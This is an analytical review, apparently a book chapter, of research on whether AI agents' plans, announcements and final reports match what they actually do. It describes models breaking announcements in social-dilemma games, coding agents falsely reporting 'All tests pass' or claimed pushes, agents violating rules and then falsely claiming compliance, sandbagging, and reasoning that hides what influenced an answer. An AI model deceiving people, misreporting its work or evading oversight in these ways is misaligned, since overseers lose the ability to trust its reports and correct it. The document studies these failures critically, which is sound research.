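Software can also compare each request with the plan before carrying it out. Suppose the coding agent plans to read the config, update the handler and run the tests. A program could turn this plan into permission to read one file, write to another and run one command. If the agent then asked to open the backup folder, the program would refuse because no permission covered that request, regardless of how much the plan influenced the model. This is stricter than the enforcement that Oota and colleagues tested, which gave the agent its next step but did not block everything else.

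Permissions can stop an agent from taking actions outside its plan, but they can't make it carry out the steps in the plan. An agent that said it would run the tests and never does has made no forbidden request. The program could block it from finishing until the log shows a test run, but a command that ran one trivial test might satisfy that rule.

Someone also has to turn the plan into permissions, and permissions that are too broad allow actions the plan didn't include. Permission to write to the handler file allows any edit to it, including one that breaks the password reset. A permitted test command can run a script that deletes files. Narrower permissions would prevent more of these actions but also block more of the work the user wanted.

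The hardest problem is that plans contain guesses. If an agent plans to edit two files and the fault turns out to be in a third, software that holds the agent to its plan prevents the repair unless the agent can amend the plan. If it can do so without approval, the software only requires it to write down each action before taking it. This produces a useful record but doesn't limit what the agent can do. If a person must approve each amendment, the limit is only as good as that person's judgement. An agent could also avoid needing amendments by writing "edit whatever the fix requires" in its plan, but a plan that broad would permit almost anything.

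As with refusals, a clean log under this kind of software doesn't show that the model would have kept to its plan without the software.

### A reader who checks

A stored plan binds an agent only if someone compares it with the log and acts on any mismatch. A supervisor watching the agent can stop it partway through the task. A reviewer can send the work back with a comment, which becomes part of the model's input. A developer can train the next version of the model on what reviewers found.

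*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring a model to declare its intentions did not clearly reduce unauthorised actions when nobody read the declarations. People often behave better when they expect someone to check, even if nobody does. Unread declarations might have a small effect of this kind on a model, but an operator shouldn't count on it.

Real readers have limits too. They may read the log too late to stop the agent from deleting a database. They may have thousands of actions to read. They may disagree about what they see, as the two readers of the household runs often did. A reader who notices a broken commitment but can't act on it may have no influence on what the agent does next.

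### Cheap talk

Payoffs can make a plan binding without software or a supervisor to enforce it, if the agent does better by keeping its word than by breaking it. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for announcements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and break without penalty.

Cheap talk has little effect in the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which five diners agree to split a bill equally. The expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10 worth of enjoyment, while the cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth. Switching from cheap to expensive gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds $6 to the bill, but the diner pays only $1.20 of that, so the switch is worth $3.80 whatever the others order. Each diner comes out $3.00 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish, and $2.00 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. If one diner announces "cheap" but orders the expensive dish while the other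 four order cheap, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead and the others $1.80 each.

In the Weakest Link, by contrast, no player gains by breaking an announcement that everyone else keeps, although nothing enforces it here either. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times their own. If all five players choose 5, each gets $5. A player who drops to 4 gets only $4.

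Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on these two games and four others, each lasting one round with three to five players. The models deviated from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, but the researchers had assigned those announcements, so a prompt could begin "You publicly announced" even though the model had announced nothing. The result therefore measures how often models depart from announcements attributed to them, rather than how well they carry out their own plans.

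Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, and they paired each situation with every announcement the player could have made. A player that ignored its announcement would therefore sometimes match it by chance. It would deviate in 50% of scenarios in a game with two actions and 83% in a game with six, or 67% on average across the six games. The overall deviation rate of 56.6% is somewhat lower than that average. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly the rates expected of a player that ignored its announcements, while the small model Qwen3-30B never deviated in one of the games, Public Goods, even though doing so would usually have earned it more.

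When they deviated, most of the models rarely acknowledged in their reasoning that they had broken a promise. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were pursuing payoffs unreflectively rather than deliberately deceiving. But a model would also be unlikely to mention breaking a promise it never made, especially when the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. Shi and colleagues suggest that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own as well. That may be true, but a model may have less reason to keep a commitment it was assigned than one it made itself.

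### Private plan, public announcement, action

In a later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds, each with three stages. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

1. Each player wrote a private plan. It stated the action the player intended, what the player would announce, and how it would react to the others.
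2. The players announced their actions in turn, and each could see the earlier announcements.
3. Each player saw all the announcements, along with its own private plan, and chose its action in private.

After the round, the players saw what everyone had announced and done. They rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and those ratings went into the next round's planning prompt.

In 18 of the 126 conditions, all five players used the same model (three models in six games). In the other 108, one or two players used a second model. Each condition had 20 repetitions of ten rounds, for a total of 1,000 individual decisions. The table shows the percentage of announcements that players broke when they all used the same model.

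| Game | Main tension | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Splitting the bill rewards expensive orders | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone loses if nobody volunteers | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
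| Public Goods | Contributing helps the group but costs the player | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

Each model's rate varied widely between games, from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2, from 0% to 62% for Claude and from 10% to 99% for Llama. Shi and colleagues write in their conclusion that the rate ranges from 0% to 98.6% for the same model, but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Their broader point holds, since no single "honesty rate" would describe any of the three models.

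Payoffs explain part of the pattern. GPT-5.2 and Claude broke the fewest announcements in the Weakest Link, where players do better by keeping them. But in the Tragedy of the Commons, all three models faced the same payoffs and broke announcements at rates of 74%, 54% and 10%. The prompts told every player to maximise its outcome, so these rates may not apply to agents given other instructions.

In principle, playing repeated rounds makes promises more binding, because a player who breaks one can lose the others' trust. GPT-5.2 players in the Diner's Dilemma gave each other trust ratings close to 1 and still broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round. This may be partly because the planning prompt mentioned past interactions but did not say that more rounds would follow, which gave the players little reason to protect their reputations.

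Claude did change in the Diner's Dilemma. It broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and 12–28% in each later round. But the average payoff stayed at almost exactly $2.00, so nearly all the players ordered the expensive dish throughout. They had started to announce what they were going to order anyway. In Anscombe's terms, they corrected the list to match the basket. The announcements became better forecasts, but there is no sign that they influenced the orders any more than before.

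In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke far fewer announcements by the last round, but their contributions to the shared pool differed. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, and its payoffs show that by then it was contributing almost nothing. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%, while its average contribution rose from nothing to about two tokens out of five. The rate of broken announcements alone doesn't reveal this difference.

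### The premeditation rate

The private plans make it possible to ask whether a player had already planned to break its announcement. Shi and colleagues define the *premeditation rate* as the share of broken announcements that also differed from the private plan. If a player plans action $p$, announces $a$ and then takes action $x$, the printed formula is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } x \neq a \text{ and } a \neq p}{\text{number of cases with } x \neq a}.$$

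Take GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where each player says yes or no to volunteering. Its 1,000 decisions divide up as follows:

| Announcement matched private plan? | Action matched announcement? | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 524 |
| No | Yes | 184 |
| Yes | No | 279 |
| No | No | 13 |

The players broke 292 announcements, 13 of which had differed from the private plan, for a premeditation rate of 4.5%. In the Diner's Dilemma, the same model broke 967 announcements, 966 of which had differed from the private plan, for a rate of 99.9%.

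The paper's text requires the action to match the private plan, but its formula doesn't. Shi and colleagues write that they don't count an action as premeditated if it matches neither the plan nor the announcement. With only two possible actions, the formula and the text always agree, because if a player announces "yes" and the plan and action both differ from that, both must be "no".

In games with six actions, the formula and the rule in the text can give different results. Suppose that players in Public Goods break ten announcements, each time announcing 5 tokens and contributing 0. They had planned to contribute 0 in six cases, 2 in two cases and 5 in the other two. The formula gives a premeditation rate of 80%, and the rule in the text gives 60%. The published rates for the three games with six actions therefore depend on which one the researchers applied, while the rates for the Diner's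 Dilemma, El Farol Bar and Volunteer's Dilemma are unaffected.

A model can follow one of its statements while breaking another. In the same counts, GPT-5.2 carried out its private plan in 99.9% of its Diner's Dilemma decisions and its public announcement in 3.3%. Both texts were in its input when it chose, so having a statement in the input was not enough to make the model follow it. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, it kept to its announcement more often than to its private plan (71% against 54%).

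Shi and colleagues call a deviation "impulsive" when the private plan and the announcement agreed but the action differed. Some of these deviations may not be impulsive. A player who planned to volunteer, announced it and then heard two others offer had new information, and would earn more by not volunteering. The private plan may have mentioned that possibility, but the score compares only the single intended action. If every volunteer reasons this way, nobody volunteers and everyone loses $5. GPT-5.2 players lost an average of $0.73 per round, but would have lost nothing if they had volunteered every time.

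A high premeditation rate shows that the private plan predicted the broken announcement, but it does not show that the plan caused it. Shi and colleagues write that their "classification captures self-reported premeditation rather than verified internal intent." The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the player would do and what it would say, which may have suggested to some models that the two could differ.

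### Breaking an announcement to one's own cost

A model may break an announcement without trying to gain at someone else's expense, as Llama did in the Diner's Dilemma. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements, slightly more than GPT-5.2. Its players announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, whereas GPT-5.2 players did the opposite. Each Llama player gave up $3.80 by ordering the cheap dish, given what the others ordered. But because all five did so, they earned an average of $2.99 per round, compared with $2.00 for the GPT-5.2 players.

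After announcing the expensive dish, Llama may have ordered the cheap one out of habit. In the one-shot games, an earlier Llama model chose the cheap dish in every scenario where the researchers had assigned it the announcement "expensive". The order doesn't show that Llama was being generous, since generosity would not explain why it announced the expensive dish. To judge whether a broken promise was selfish, an evaluator has to look at who gained from the action, and even that won't settle the motive.

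The mixed groups are harder to explain. A single Llama player among four Claude players earned $0.02 per round in the Diner's Dilemma when it announced first, while each Claude player earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other players' announcements as commitments, whereas Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as non-binding. Some of their data fit this explanation poorly. In the group with four Claude players, Llama's orders matched the Claude players' announcements 55% of the time, but Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. And when two Llama players joined three GPT-5.2 players, the Llama players earned more, $4.38 to $1.53. The safest conclusion is that each model's behaviour among copies of itself does not predict how a mixed group will treat announcements.

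### Strong commitment in every run

An operator might hope to avoid these problems by asking an agent directly how committed it is. In their study of replaced models, Kang and colleagues began every run by asking the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, before presenting the dilemma. A separate model graded the answer from 1 (no commitment to compliance) to 5 (absolute commitment).

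Every answer scored 4 or 5, including those from agents without the persona and memory. In the standard condition, which included both, the average was at least 4.90 for each model. Yet after someone challenged their first choice, GLM-5.3-Flash violated the policy in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma-4-31B in 2.9%. Kang and colleagues define the "say-do gap" as the share of runs that contain both a strong commitment and a violation. Since every run began with a strong commitment, the gap equals the violation rate.

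These agents chose a compliant option in well over 90% of runs, so their commitments were broadly accurate as general forecasts. But they gave the same answers whether or not a violation followed. The question was also very general, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a question about a specific policy might have distinguished the models better. An operator who replaced Gemma with GLM would have received equally strong assurances from both models but seen about twice as many violations after the change.

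## What reports written afterwards add

A final report is meant to describe what happened, so it can be false. The model writes it from the text in its input, which often still includes the plan, so the report is not independent evidence of what the model did. The model is likely to write "I ran the tests" after a test run, but also after a plan that ends with "run the tests".

### Three records from one session

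In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared plans, logs and reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The researchers looked in each session for the stated plan, the action log and the agent's last message to the user, which they treated as its final report.

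To compare prose with tool calls, they reduced each record to a sequence of action types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running a command), NETWORK (fetching something from the internet), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists or helper agents) and OTHER. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the planned steps and the claims in the report.

Suppose the login repair had gone like this:

| Stated plan | Action log | Final report |
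|---|---|---|
| READ the config | READ the config | |
| WRITE to the handler | WRITE to the handler | WRITE: "I updated the handler" |
| | NETWORK: fetch a documentation page | |
| | WRITE to the handler | |
| | READ the handler | |
| EXECUTE the tests | | EXECUTE: "and ran the tests" |

*Divergence* measures how much of the plan $P$ is missing from the log $L$:

$$\text{Div}(P, L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}.$$

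LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that both records contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. It gives partial credit, unlike the pass-or-fail order test of Oota and colleagues. The log above contains READ and then WRITE but no EXECUTE, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report $R$ refers to:

$$\text{Om}(L, R) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of logged actions that a claim matches}}{|L|}.$$

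Each claim can match at most one action. "I updated the handler" matches one edit and "ran the tests" matches none, so the claims cover one of the five actions and omission is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80.

*Repair* measures whether the report fits the plan better than it fits the log:

$$C(R, X) = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, X)}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Rep} = C(R, P) - C(R, L).$$

The plan contains both of the report's types in order, and the log contains only one of them. Repair is therefore 1 − 1/2, or 0.50. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. If the agent had written "I checked the documentation and updated the handler", the score would have been −0.50.

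With only six action types, these measures can miss a false report. If the agent's last action had been a command that searched the test files for a word, it would have been classed as EXECUTE, and divergence and repair would both have dropped to zero even though "I ran the tests" would still have been false.

### What the reports left out

Average omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, so the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is due to the reports being short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could match at most 7% of the 59. For example, "I read the config files" would match one read even if the agent had read twelve files. A session can also include several requests from the developer, and the agent's last message may cover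 only the latest one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a model to list the actions that each report implied. They scored the list with F1, a measure that combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of logged actions that the list includes. The average was 0.20, which they loosely describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. If every listed action were correct, an F1 of 0.20 would mean that the list covered only 11% of the log.

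According to the paper's abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. But the body of the paper reports that omission was 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, after allowing for the length of the session and the report. In a session of 59 actions, that is about one more unmentioned action. The effect hardly matters in practice, but it is statistically clear, so the abstract is wrong about omission. For recoverability, the paper reports only that it didn't vary with divergence, which doesn't show whether it varied with later correction.

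Counting actions also reveals little about whether a report leaves out anything important. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for such omissions with 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. A model scored 52.0% when it had read only the agent's accumulated reports and 92.7% when it had read the full record of the work. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so the information was usually available to them when they wrote their reports.

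One agent was working on Django, a framework for building websites. It found that with certain custom user accounts, changing a password and then visiting from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not convey this risk. Reports on successful work had similar gaps. For 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, readers of the reports still scored 35 points lower at the end.

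Some of the questions concerned details that no supervisor would need, but the gap was about the same, at 36 points, on a sample of questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision. The most common problem was a mention with too little detail to be useful, such as a reference to a test that left out what the test covered. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to such mentions. When Xu and colleagues added only a mention of a missing fact to a report, scores didn't improve. Adding the supporting evidence raised scores by 19 points over the mention alone.

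### Reports that lean towards the plan

Agents in the SWE-chat sessions abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, but that figure has errors in both directions. A planned step counts as abandoned only if its type of action never occurs, so an agent that planned to run the tests but ran a text search instead would get credit for the step. Some steps counted as abandoned may never have been part of a plan. When the researchers checked 171 of the steps that Claude Haiku 4.5 had extracted, they found that 33 were not in the agent's text.

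Most reports did not resemble the plan more than the log. The median repair score over 2,327 sessions was zero, and 38.7% of sessions scored above zero. But repair scores tended to be higher in sessions that diverged more from the plan (Spearman rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports move back towards those plans.

I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the formulas produce some of the correlation on their own. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. Anything the report shares with the plan, it then also shares with the log, so repair cannot be positive. More generally, take the longest sequence that the report and the plan share, and delete the planned steps that are missing from the log. There are at most $|P| \times \text{Div}$ of these, and the log contains everything that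 remains. It follows that

$$\text{Rep} \le \frac{|P|}{|R|}\,\text{Div}.$$

A typical session in this study has six planned steps and four claims. With those numbers, a session with a divergence of 0.2 can't have a repair score above 0.3, and the highest possible score rises with divergence. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, which left the result almost unchanged, but this doesn't remove the limit. They could find out how much of the correlation is built in by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and recalculating the correlation.

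Even a real drift towards the plan would not show that the agent meant to mislead anyone. The plan is a convenient outline for a summary and is often still in the model's input. Training on tidy accounts of completed work could have the same effect. A report with a high repair score can also be true. Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and does so with a command that the researchers' rules classify as EXECUTE. The statement "I edited the file" would then be true, even though it matched the plan and not the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that their data show neither intent nor inaccuracy about outcomes.

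### Plans as maps

The idea that people read plans back into their actions is much older than language models. Suchman (1985), in the Xerox PARC report *Plans and Situated Actions*, examined how AI researchers treated plans as models for action. In the abstract, she argues that people respond to each other and to their circumstances as they go, and that plans derive from that activity. She opposed the view that a plan comes first and prescribes the action at every level of detail.

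*Planer og situert handling* (Svein, 2023) quotes a passage from Suchman's 1987 book in which she compares a plan to a map, which does not control the traveller's movements. Similarly, the coding agent's plan to "update the handler" leaves the choice of edits open. Someone who later describes the edits as carrying out the plan can make the plan seem more specific than it was.

According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that plans do control action and that departures from them are exceptions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think their own results fit Suchman's account better, because departures were routine and didn't predict whether a developer would later change the code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). But the agents carried out nearly three-quarters of their planned steps, which Vera and Simon could cite in their favour. Neither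 figure shows whether the plan caused those steps.

Schmidt, who accepts the situated view within limits, argues that researchers should study how people use written plans and procedures to coordinate their work. The use of a plan matters for agents too, because a plan that software has turned into permissions limits what the agent may do as well as guiding it.

### "All tests pass"

In one SWE-chat session, the agent's final report included the claim "All tests pass." The log showed twelve actions, all READ or EXECUTE, and every EXECUTE was a text search through the test files, so the agent had not run any tests. The tests might have passed if run, but none of the logged actions could have shown that. In other sessions, an agent reported pushing its changes to a shared repository when the log contained no push, or creating a request to merge code when it had only inspected existing work.

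Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had planned to measure how common such claims were. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, and a model judged the rest. To check the model's verdicts, they had a human coder who couldn't see them decide whether any logged action supported each of 99 claims the model had judged.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human coder: supported | 29 | 7 |
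| Human coder: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge called 67% of the claims supported, and the human coder 36%. Their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa 0.19). The coder accepted fewer than half (29) of the 66 claims that the judge accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. Without the hand check, they could have published that figure as a main finding.

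The human judgements are uncertain too. In an earlier round that allowed the answer "partial", 77% of the judgements were "partial", which suggests that many of the claims were hard to classify. There is only one set of human judgements, so nobody can tell how often a second careful reader would have agreed with them.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had people annotate 435 reports from the same collection. They found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. (They call such claims "unfaithful", meaning untrue to the work, which is different from faithfulness to the process behind an answer.)

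This is hard to reconcile with the judge's 35.3%, which is a share of claims rather than reports. If a third of claims were unsupported and errors fell at random, about 80% of four-claim reports would contain at least one unsupported claim. Errors probably cluster in some reports, but the standards for judging claims also differed. For example, Yang and colleagues accepted an agent's claim that an installation had created a certain file because the command normally creates it, although the agent never checked.

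An agent can also run a real test and then claim much more than the result supports. In one session, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. In another session, 225 tests passed and the agent wrote "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository. An evaluator who only checked the log for a successful test run would have accepted both reports.

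Overstated success of this kind made up 69% of the 339 problem claims that Yang and colleagues classified. They started from cases where a user had challenged the report and the agent had conceded, so the sample probably overrepresents errors that users notice, such as a plugin that hangs.

Their study also suggests a model judge can do much better than the one that failed. They gave GPT-6 Astra their list of common discrepancies and told it to compare each claim with the records. It caught 87% of the claims that the annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, the figures were 60% and 79%. The same team designed the list and annotated the reports, though, so the judge might agree less well with other people's annotations.

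### Reports after a broken rule

The errors described so far could come from carelessness or a chance mistake in summarising, but a report that conceals a broken rule is harder to excuse. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that could be completed only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice without a required signature. In some runs, the software also prompted the agent to keep going until the task was finished.

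A model judge classified the final reports from 178 runs in which the agent broke the rule under this pressure but had stopped short without it. Adding up the results for the 12 models gives these totals:

| Final report | Runs |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed compliance | 60 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation without justifying it | 24 |
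| Left the violation out | 2 |

Some models falsely claimed compliance far more often than others. Gemma 4 26B did so in 12 of 20 reports, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers. Its final report listed the update as a draft still awaiting approval.

In 89% of the judged violations where the rule came from an internal document, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Ignorance of the rule is therefore unlikely to explain most of the false reports, but this still doesn't show what produced them. The counts also depend on the judge. Lee and colleagues had it label 21 runs twice, which tests its consistency but not its accuracy.

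### Training a model to confess

Training might make false reports more common. If a grader rewards answers that look successful, a model can get a higher reward by claiming success than by admitting failure. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to write a second report, called a *confession*, that is rewarded separately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and adds some later results.

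The model first answers the user and receives the usual reward for the answer. It is then prompted to write a confession listing what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did each of those things, and any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can earn a second reward by admitting it.

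The judge of the confession can also make mistakes. Suppose a model that cheated could get a false denial past the judge half the time. If the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time, the model still gets more reward on average by admitting that it cheated. Barak and colleagues expect this to usually be the case, because a model that has cheated can point to exactly what it did. Checking one admitted fault is easier for the judge than searching a whole answer for faults.

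One test of the idea used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training, it learned to put the required number after each sentence whether or not it was correct, so one sentence marked "(12)" has 11 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting wrong counts in the answers. The same judge rewarded the confessions, yet their accuracy in these cases rose to nearly 100%.

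In a later analysis, the researchers used several tests of bad behaviour that differed from the training tasks to compare the model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed a specific objective and less likely to say it was unsure. This is a useful improvement, but the model didn't necessarily become more honest. It may have learned to check its answers more thoroughly.

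Results got worse on a test for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

A confession is most useful when it names a fault that someone can check. If the coding agent confesses that it never ran the tests, a reviewer can quickly confirm this from the log. A confession that admits nothing is much weaker evidence. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a fault caused by confusion than one they had committed deliberately. An agent that mistook a text search for a test run could therefore repeat the mistake in its confession. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may answer questions honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody asked about.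 Anthropic, which develops Claude, similarly notes on its alignment blog that a model can conceal a great deal without stating anything false.

A confession is also not an authoritative account of what caused an answer. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have better access to its own earlier processing than an outside monitor does, since the same network writes the answer and the confession. They had not yet checked whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's, which would be one way to test this. They did try confessions on tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, and in many of these tests, a monitor that used the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

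In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a simpler method, training models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The training carried over to questions about hidden objectives. Interrogating the trained models detected those objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98, while the untrained baseline lied under the same questioning and scored 0. Li and colleagues report that the trained models also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objectives' details. However, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in a 2026 follow-up that the method leads models to make more mistakes on questions similar to those used in training.

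Models can also confess to things that aren't true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), which describes experiments on models with implanted hidden behaviours, reproduces a confession from a control model that had none. The control model claimed goals such as maximising user engagement and collecting data. The confession was specific and sounded alarming, but its details came largely from the wording of the question. The action log can settle an admission about a missing test run, but not one about goals.

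## Whether the plan or its reasons caused the action

Suppose the coding agent writes "I'll run the tests, because a fault here would lock users out" in a hundred tasks, and runs the tests in all hundred. Even this perfect match between plan and action does not show that the plan caused the test runs, or that the risk to users had any influence on them.

### Four causal arrangements

At least four arrangements of causes can produce the same plan followed by the same action.

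The plan text may influence the action. If a coding agent's plan includes the words "run the tests", those words are in its input when it finishes its edit, and they make a test command more likely to come next.

An earlier internal state may produce both the plan and the action. As a model reads a request, it computes numbers for each token, which it can use when producing any later token. If those numbers represent login code as risky, they could lead first to the words "run the tests" and several minutes later to the test command, even if the words had no effect on the command.

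An agent may make a choice first and then write a reason to fit it. Suppose the user mentions that the reviewer likes to see test output. The agent decides to run the tests because of that remark, then gives a respectable reason, the risk to users. If the user had said that the reviewer hates slow builds, the agent would have skipped the tests and given an equally respectable reason, perhaps that the change was small.

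The plan may also have no effect on the action, if training taught the model to end its plans with "run the tests" and, separately, to run tests after editing code. Anthropic researchers found something similar in 2025 with a model's later explanation of its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, one path inside the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition separately.

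The table shows what an evaluator should expect from each arrangement when the agent's own plan ends with "run the tests".

| Arrangement | Delete the plan | Change it to "skip the tests" | Swap in another run's plan, ending "ask the user to test" | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text steers the action | Test runs become rarer, unless something else also prompts them | The agent skips the tests | The agent asks the user to test | None needed |
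| An earlier state produces both | The agent still runs the tests | It still runs them | It still runs them | Change the internal state: the plan and the action both change |
| The choice comes first | The agent still runs the tests | It still runs them | It still runs them | Change what settled the choice: the action changes, and a new rationale defends it |
| The text is idle | The agent still runs the tests | It still runs them | It still runs them | Change what prompts the action: the action changes and the plan stays the same |

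Editing the plan can show that the text steers the action, but it can't distinguish between the other three arrangements, because in all of them the model still runs the tests however the plan is edited. To tell those three apart, an evaluator has to change something that comes before the plan, such as the user's message, or read and edit the numbers inside the model.

An evaluator who only deletes an agent's plan can misjudge the plan's effect. Suppose the agent runs the tests in 90 of 100 trials with its own plan, in 85 with the plan deleted, and in 20 with a plan that says "skip the tests". A plan can change what this agent does, but the agent would usually run the tests even without one. An evaluator who tried only deletion would conclude that the plan hardly matters, while trying only the altered plan would make it seem to control the agent. When deleting the plan, the evaluator also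 has to remove every copy, since the agent may have repeated it in its chain of thought.

### A plan that works and a reason that is false

A plan can steer an action by being in the input, even if the reasons it gives aren't the ones that led to it. Suppose the agent writes, "I'll edit the handler, because the config points to a dead address", but it actually chose the handler because the user's request named that file. The written plan can still keep the agent working on the handler through a long task. If an evaluator deletes the plan and the agent then edits something else, the plan was a cause of the edits, but the dead address still wasn't why the agent chose the handler.

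To test the stated reason, the evaluator would correct the dead address in the config and have the agent plan again. If the agent still plans to edit the handler but gives a different reason, the dead address made no difference to the plan.

A plan can also state the right reason for an action without causing the action. Suppose the model's internal computations represent the risk to users, and this leads the model both to write the plan and to run the test. The plan can then correctly give that risk as the reason for the test, even though deleting the plan would change nothing. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) similarly says that reasoning a model writes after its conclusion is fixed may still be faithful, though there is less reason to expect it.

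### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most tests of stated reasons change the input. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to models trained to write long chains of thought, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

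Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. The hints included an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, and grading code that gave away the answer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. In those 10,276 runs, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged the hint least often (35.5%) when it was an earlier answer attributed to them.

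These percentages depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa 0.06). A gap of a few points between two models therefore means very little, although the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss.

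Whether an evaluator finds an acknowledgement also depends on which text they read. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) likewise reports that the visible answer omitted the hint in 55.4% of the cases where the chain of thought acknowledged its influence. In 11.8% of influenced cases, neither text acknowledged it. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that an answer is a summary and leaves most things out. Under either explanation, the chain of thought is a better place than the answer to look for what influenced the model.

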